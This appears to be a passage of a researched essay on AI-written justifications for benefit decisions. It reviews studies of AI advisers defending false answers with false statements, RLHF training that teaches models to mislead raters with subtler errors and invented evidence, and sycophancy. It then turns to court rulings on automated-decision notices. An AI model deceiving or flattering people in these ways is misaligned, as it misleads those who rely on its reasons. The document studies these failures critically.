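AI advisers gave up defending some false answers more often than others. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. Advisers who had to argue for day 5, rather than the correct day 9, gave up in 54 percent of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, no adviser ever gave up. A one-line calculation disproves the sourdough claim, but few claims about care needs are that easy to check. Newer models may also give up less often. GPT-5, the adviser in Experiment 4, never gave up in 702 conversations, although the researchers had removed the questions on which its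 predecessor gave up most often.

The advisers also made false statements in 94 percent of the conversations in which they defended a false answer. Flattery in the opening message was the only tactic that predicted success in those conversations, but nobody assigned it at random, so it may not have caused the success. The results may not carry over to a dispute about how much risk of a fall is tolerable, because the advisers had been told to mislead, the participants had nothing at stake, and every question had a known answer.

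### Training on human approval

A model can also learn to mislead without being told to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in questions about long passages and in programming problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to test a program. RLHF raised people's approval of the outputs in all three set-ups but barely changed correctness.

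| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, rewards based on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, rewards based on ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, rewards for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their causal errors were subtler, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One persuaded its reader with made-up statistics about open-access publishing. The training seems to have removed only the defects that readers notice.

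Later work has cast doubt on how far this reflects ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) points out that the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings wasn't given the passage. When the critics reran one of the three set-ups with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

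The critics didn't repeat the tests on people, so the finding that readers approved many more of the trained model's wrong answers still stands. They also accept that training on approval gives models some incentive to mislead. Their rerun suggests that this incentive is strongest when neither the model nor the rater can find out the truth. That describes the home-care file fairly well. If nobody has watched the woman stand up since her surgery, a system trained on care managers' approval could learn what convinces them but not whether she can manage.

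Other evidence suggests that answers can win approval without being honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80 percent. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when such rater preferences push a model towards agreeing with its users.

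Making a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training after the initial learning phase made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and prompting up to 27 percent. Both methods worked by getting the models to use more information, and where they increased persuasiveness, they reduced factual accuracy. A letter full of specific claims may therefore look better supported than A but contain more errors.

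AI judges are also vulnerable. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that plausible explanations made them more likely to accept wrong answers about images.

### What helps readers

Feedback has the clearest evidence, but the woman's care manager would rarely get any. A wrong cut may be discovered only after a fall, which could have other causes. To provide feedback, the service could send a nurse to visit a random sample of clients and tell the care manager how often the system was right. That would show how far to trust the system in general, but not which of the other clients' files it had got wrong.

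The debate experiments showed that hearing reasons on both sides can help with individual cases. The benefit was smaller when Recchia and colleagues only added a short argument for each answer.

Checking sources is less reliable than it sounds. Wen and colleagues' readers had the passage in front of them and used their full three minutes, but they still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. A selective quotation passes this kind of check because it is in the passage. Searching online didn't protect Recchia and colleagues' participants from wrong answers either. If the woman checks A against her file, she will find that the form does say "independent", but she won't learn about the phone call unless the file records how the assessment took place.

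Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognize invalid arguments, but they didn't test such training. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) pursues this through Socratic questioning, in which a teacher asks questions instead of supplying answers. Recognizing irrelevant arguments would do little to help the woman if models rarely make them and readers keep believing the verdict anyway. A habit of thinking arguments through may matter more. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, while self-rated expertise made no reliable difference.

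Walton's critical questions seem well suited to this problem. *Critical Questions Generation* describes them as memory devices that help students evaluate arguments. However, a search found no trials that gave such questions to people reading AI justifications. Henselmans and colleagues put the questions to models, and Favero and colleagues had models write them.

The closest experiment is an earlier one that Danry and colleagues describe, in which an AI system turned its explanations into questions for the reader. People who got these questions were better at telling whether statements were logically flawed than people who got no help and people who got ordinary explanations from a system that was always right. But the system chose the questions. If the system that wrote A also chose the woman's questions, it could avoid asking about the phone call, which a fixed list would at least prevent.

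Who answers the questions would also matter. Participants in about half of Jones and colleagues' conversations already asked the adviser probing questions, but only the adviser replied. The woman would need the assessor's answer or the record of the call to find out whether the assessor saw her stand up.

A useful trial could give people letters like hers, with and without Walton's six questions, and let them consult the records. Some letters would rest on a false premise, some on too little evidence, and some on an outdated report, a flaw the six questions don't cover. The researchers would also need to include sound letters, because questions that only made readers more suspicious would lead them to reject more good decisions as well as more bad ones.

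## What courts and laws require of automated reasons

Experiments can measure whether readers notice a flawed argument, but courts and legislators decide what a letter must contain. Two disputes, one over a phone contract in Vienna and the other over home-care hours in Arkansas, show what they have required in practice. The Arkansas dispute closely resembles the invented case.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

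A mobile operator in Austria refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company sent CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

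An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the October 2019 ruling.

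The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a way she can understand, and she must be able to tell which of her personal data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. If the court confirms that the two results differed, the company must also explain how it reached the one behind the refusal.

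In Toulmin's terms, "equal weighting" was only part of a warrant, with no data. CK couldn't tell which facts about her had counted, or how weighting them equally led to a refusal. The company also hadn't answered the objection that her score was good. But the ruling doesn't require the company to provide backing, which here would be evidence that people with CK's characteristics tend not to pay their phone bills.

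The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal duty, whether or not an adequate argument needs it. A good reason that the company made up afterwards wouldn't comply, though it is less clear how CK could detect that. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted her to receive the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not require this. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

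The ruling could matter for systems that only make recommendations. In an earlier case, SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A care manager who nearly always accepts the system's figure might be in a similar position, although the score in SCHUFA came from a separate company.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

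Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of care disabled people on Medicaid received. The state's Department of Human Services then introduced a formula that grouped people by diagnosis and by their answers to questions about their needs. Of the people assessed by May 2016, 47 percent lost hours and 43 percent gained them, according to Legal Aid figures in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

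Recipients sued in federal and state courts, which found different faults. The federal case, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, began with two plaintiffs, Bradley Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs. A July 2016 order in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) dismissed Ledgerwood's claims for lack of standing and barred the state from cutting Jacobs's benefits before a final decision. After a three-day trial, the court ruled for Jacobs on her claim that the notices were inadequate and for the state on her claim about the lack of ascertainable standards. The judge gave the reasons orally, so the written judgment doesn't record them or the wording of the notices.

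The court did specify what later notices had to contain. As quoted in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), they had to:

- use plain and clear terms;
- explain why benefits were being reduced;
- refer specifically to the method, where applicable;
- be as specific as reasonably practicable about the person's health conditions and the benefits lost.

The last item requires data, and the two before it require a warrant. Argument A would probably fall short because it cites a score and a guideline but no facts about the woman's health. To comply, the service might have to write that she can get out of bed unaided, which she could dispute at once. The service would also have to explain the change from 20 hours, because A gives a reason for 12 but not for setting aside the nurse's report, which supported 20.

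Other courts have rejected similar gaps in notices. The Eighth Circuit cites an Illinois case in which the only basis the notice gave for the cut was "the individual assessment and the medical documents provided", and the court let the recipients' claim go ahead. In *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused to approve a more detailed form of notice because it didn't explain why budgets had fallen. The court describes how the state's software started one person's budget at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for age, added $8,881.87 for living situation, made further adjustments, and exported the figures into a notice. Such a list shows how this year's budget adds up, but the recipient also needs to know what changed since last year.

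Seven recipients brought the state case in January 2017 over how Arkansas had adopted the formula. They said their hours had fallen by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Midpage's summary lists the results, including going without food, remaining in soiled clothing and being at higher risk of falls. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours. In May 2018 a judge ruled that the public notice of the new rules hadn't referred to "the specific nature and significance" of the change in method, in the words of the Arkansas Department of Human Services. The judge barred the department from using the formula until it had adopted the rule properly. The formula covered about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018).

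No one here had a chance to object to the warrant before it applied to anyone. Leofante and colleagues distinguish contesting one output from contesting the whole model, and the federal and state cases divide roughly along those lines.

Neither court held that the formula gave people the wrong number of hours, which limited what the recipients won. The department readopted the formula through an emergency rule, and the state Supreme Court overturned a finding that this was contempt of court. The chief justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have "circumvented" the May ruling, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state couldn't simply go back to nurses' judgement either, because the federal Medicaid agency had said it wouldn't approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the same newspaper.

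In 2019 the department switched to a different assessment and algorithm, and similar complaints followed. Jacqueline Dearmore's care fell from 143 to 103 hours a month. She alleged in *Elder v. Putnam* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021) that the notice gave no specific reasons and didn't identify the change as a reduction. Officials argued that she had no clearly established right to a more detailed notice. The Eighth Circuit rejected that argument in December 2022, six years after the Jacobs ruling. It was deciding only whether her case could proceed, so it assumed that her allegations were true.

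### Who has to prove what

Most rules on automated decisions require reasons for a decision but not proof that the decision is right.

| Rule | What the other side must do | What the affected person must do | Who loses if the merits stay unresolved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | Ask | Not specified |
| US Medicaid notices | Explain a cut in advance, and continue benefits during a timely appeal | Appeal in time | Not settled by the rulings above |
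| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Ask | Not specified |
| US credit refusals | Give the specific principal reasons | Ask, if the notice only offers reasons on request | Not specified |
| EU Product Liability Directive, Article 10 | Disclose evidence, and rebut any presumption | Prove damage, a defect and a causal link, or establish a presumption | The injured person, unless a presumption applies |

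The Medicaid rules come closest to protecting the woman's existing hours. The state has to give at least ten days' notice before cutting her care, and if she appeals in time, it can't make the cut until after a hearing. This works like a presumption in favour of the 20 hours, but only until the appeal is decided.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reduce essential benefits, so a system used for home-care decisions could be covered. The date Article 86 takes effect needs checking. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026, but *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) gives 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed postponing the main duties for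 high-risk systems. As of December 2026, a search found no official text confirming how the final changes affect Article 86.

The US credit rules in Regulation B, a federal regulation, are older and more specific about reasons. A lender that refuses credit can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The lender must therefore give faithful data, but the commentary explicitly excuses it from giving a warrant. Regulators can revise the commentary, so lenders need to check the current version.

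The Product Liability Directive deals with harm, not reasons. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products, including software, that reach the market after that date. Courts have probably not applied its presumptions yet. A search didn't establish which countries will meet the deadline.

Suppose the woman falls after losing eight hours of care, breaks a hip, and sues the company that made the software. She would normally have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Under Article 10, a court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, for instance because the software is so complex. The company can then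 try to rebut the presumption.

This is an unusually direct response to the problem that the operator or developer has the records. But it would help her only if she suffered harm the Directive covers, such as personal injury or property damage. Losing the hours wouldn't count by itself. A well-argued letter wouldn't decide the case either, because a company could have an excellent argument for 12 hours and still have sold defective software.

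### How often do people challenge these decisions and win?

The available figures are far too limited to answer this. The Arkansas plaintiffs said the department received 497 appeals about the home-care programme in 2019. If the programme still had about 8,000 recipients, that was roughly one appeal for every 16 people. The court's account doesn't include the number of people whose care was cut that year or the number of appeals that succeeded.

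The plaintiffs also said that about 30 people had appealed in time and asked to keep their care, but lost some or all of it anyway. One of them, Dearmore, appealed within a week and ticked the box asking for her care to continue. The department still cut it for three months and restored it only after she sued. The department conceded that it had wrongly interrupted the plaintiffs' care, but called this a mistake.

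Her case shows why even a success rate would be hard to interpret. She got her hours back, but no court had decided that she needed 143 hours rather than 103. A useful record would separate wins by whether the facts were wrong, the agency misapplied a rule, or it missed a procedural step. It would also have to count people who never appealed, since they may have had equally good cases.

A search also found no published results on whether automated arbitration systems that draft reasoned awards reach sound decisions in real disputes, or whether the losing side finds the reasons acceptable.

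### Is computational argumentation the best fit?

Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that computational argumentation is "best positioned" to meet the technical and legal requirements of transparency. Their main reason is that argument graphs can represent the objections, replies and burdens of proof that make up a legal dispute. They say that explanations based on examples or rules can't be challenged, and so don't satisfy laws that require contestable explanations.

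The Dun & Bradstreet ruling is hard to reconcile with that last step. Prajescu and Confalonieri count counterfactuals as example-based explanations, and the Court of Justice said that a counterfactual could be enough. Huang and Grote's doubts about counterfactuals may be a reason to think the Court asks too little, but they don't show that the law requires an argument graph.

The paper supports its case with worked examples, not tests in courts, and at least one of the examples is wrong. In it, a publisher accuses a blogger called Bob of breaking copyright law by quoting extracts from a new book. Prajescu and Confalonieri say the publisher wins because preferred semantics accepts all five of its arguments. But Bob's argument that he named the book and its author attacks the publisher's main claim, and nothing attacks Bob's argument, so the main claim can't belong to any admissible set. Bob's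 claim that he acted lawfully also fails, because the publisher's argument that his article competed with the book defeats it. As in the home-care graph, several supporting points are accepted, but neither side's main claim is.

The graph seems to lack an obvious reply, that naming the author doesn't by itself make a quotation lawful. Adding it would let the publisher win after all. The mistake is easy to correct because the arrows are explicit, which supports the paper's view that structured arguments make errors easier to find. But somebody has to check the graph, and CK or the woman would probably have accepted the announced winner.

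In another of the paper's examples, a driver hit a child who was crossing on a red light. The two sides' arguments about whether the driver was paying attention attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, and the child's claim stands in only one. The paper mentions that the driver has to prove he took care. This burden of proof, rather than the semantics, would decide the case.

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, propose a formal procedure for challenging a decision. Applied to the home-care case, it would go roughly like this:

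1. The care service states that the woman should get 12 hours, without giving evidence.
2. She states the opposite, which has the same effect as asking why.
3. The service gives argument A.
4. She either disputes one of A's premises or offers a stronger argument for a conflicting conclusion.
5. They continue until one side can't give a strong enough reply. If that is the service, her appeal succeeds.

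So a bare denial is enough to make the service give reasons, and she can deny each premise in the same way. This suits someone who suspects the decision is wrong but can't see the file. It also fills a gap in the GDPR, which, as Dignum and colleagues point out, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but doesn't specify a procedure.

Like Tajouri and colleagues, Dignum and colleagues want a justification as well as an explanation. A lender that considered an applicant's age would have to connect this to an acceptable policy, such as requiring that the loan end before retirement. A US credit notice can leave out this warrant.

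To automate the procedure, the institution would have to define which kinds of argument and evidence it accepts. D would probably qualify as what Dignum and colleagues call a "misplaced counts-as" argument, because its claim is that a score from a ten-minute phone call should not count as showing independence. A service could leave that type off its list, though Dignum and colleagues say people should be able to contest the list too. They cite a prototype arbitrator but report no results from it, and say the approach still needs empirical validation.

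The main objection to both proposals is that courts demand less than a complete argument. That seems right about the letter itself. These rulings required the first notice to give the person enough information to start arguing. None of them required it to prove that the decision was correct, supply backing for the formula, or answer every foreseeable objection. A full graph might be a worse notice than a short letter, since the Court of Justice doesn't accept a detailed account of every step as an explanation. Prajescu and Confalonieri suggest adjusting the level of detail to the reader, which could help.

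Courts also require things that an argument cannot provide. Arkansas had to consult the public before changing its method and keep paying for care during appeals. Dearmore's three months of reduced care would still have been unlawful even if the notice had included a cogent argument for 103 hours.

Argumentation theory is still useful in practice here, but its simplest tools seem to fit best. An agency could check that each notice states the data behind the decision, the rule connecting the data to the outcome, and the reason the outcome differs from last year's. Toulmin's layout covers the first two, and a Legal Aid lawyer could apply it without software. Formal models would be more useful at the hearing, when both sides have submitted arguments and someone has to work out which ones stand. They could also show a hearing officer that the outcome depends on a burden of proof the rules haven't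 assigned.
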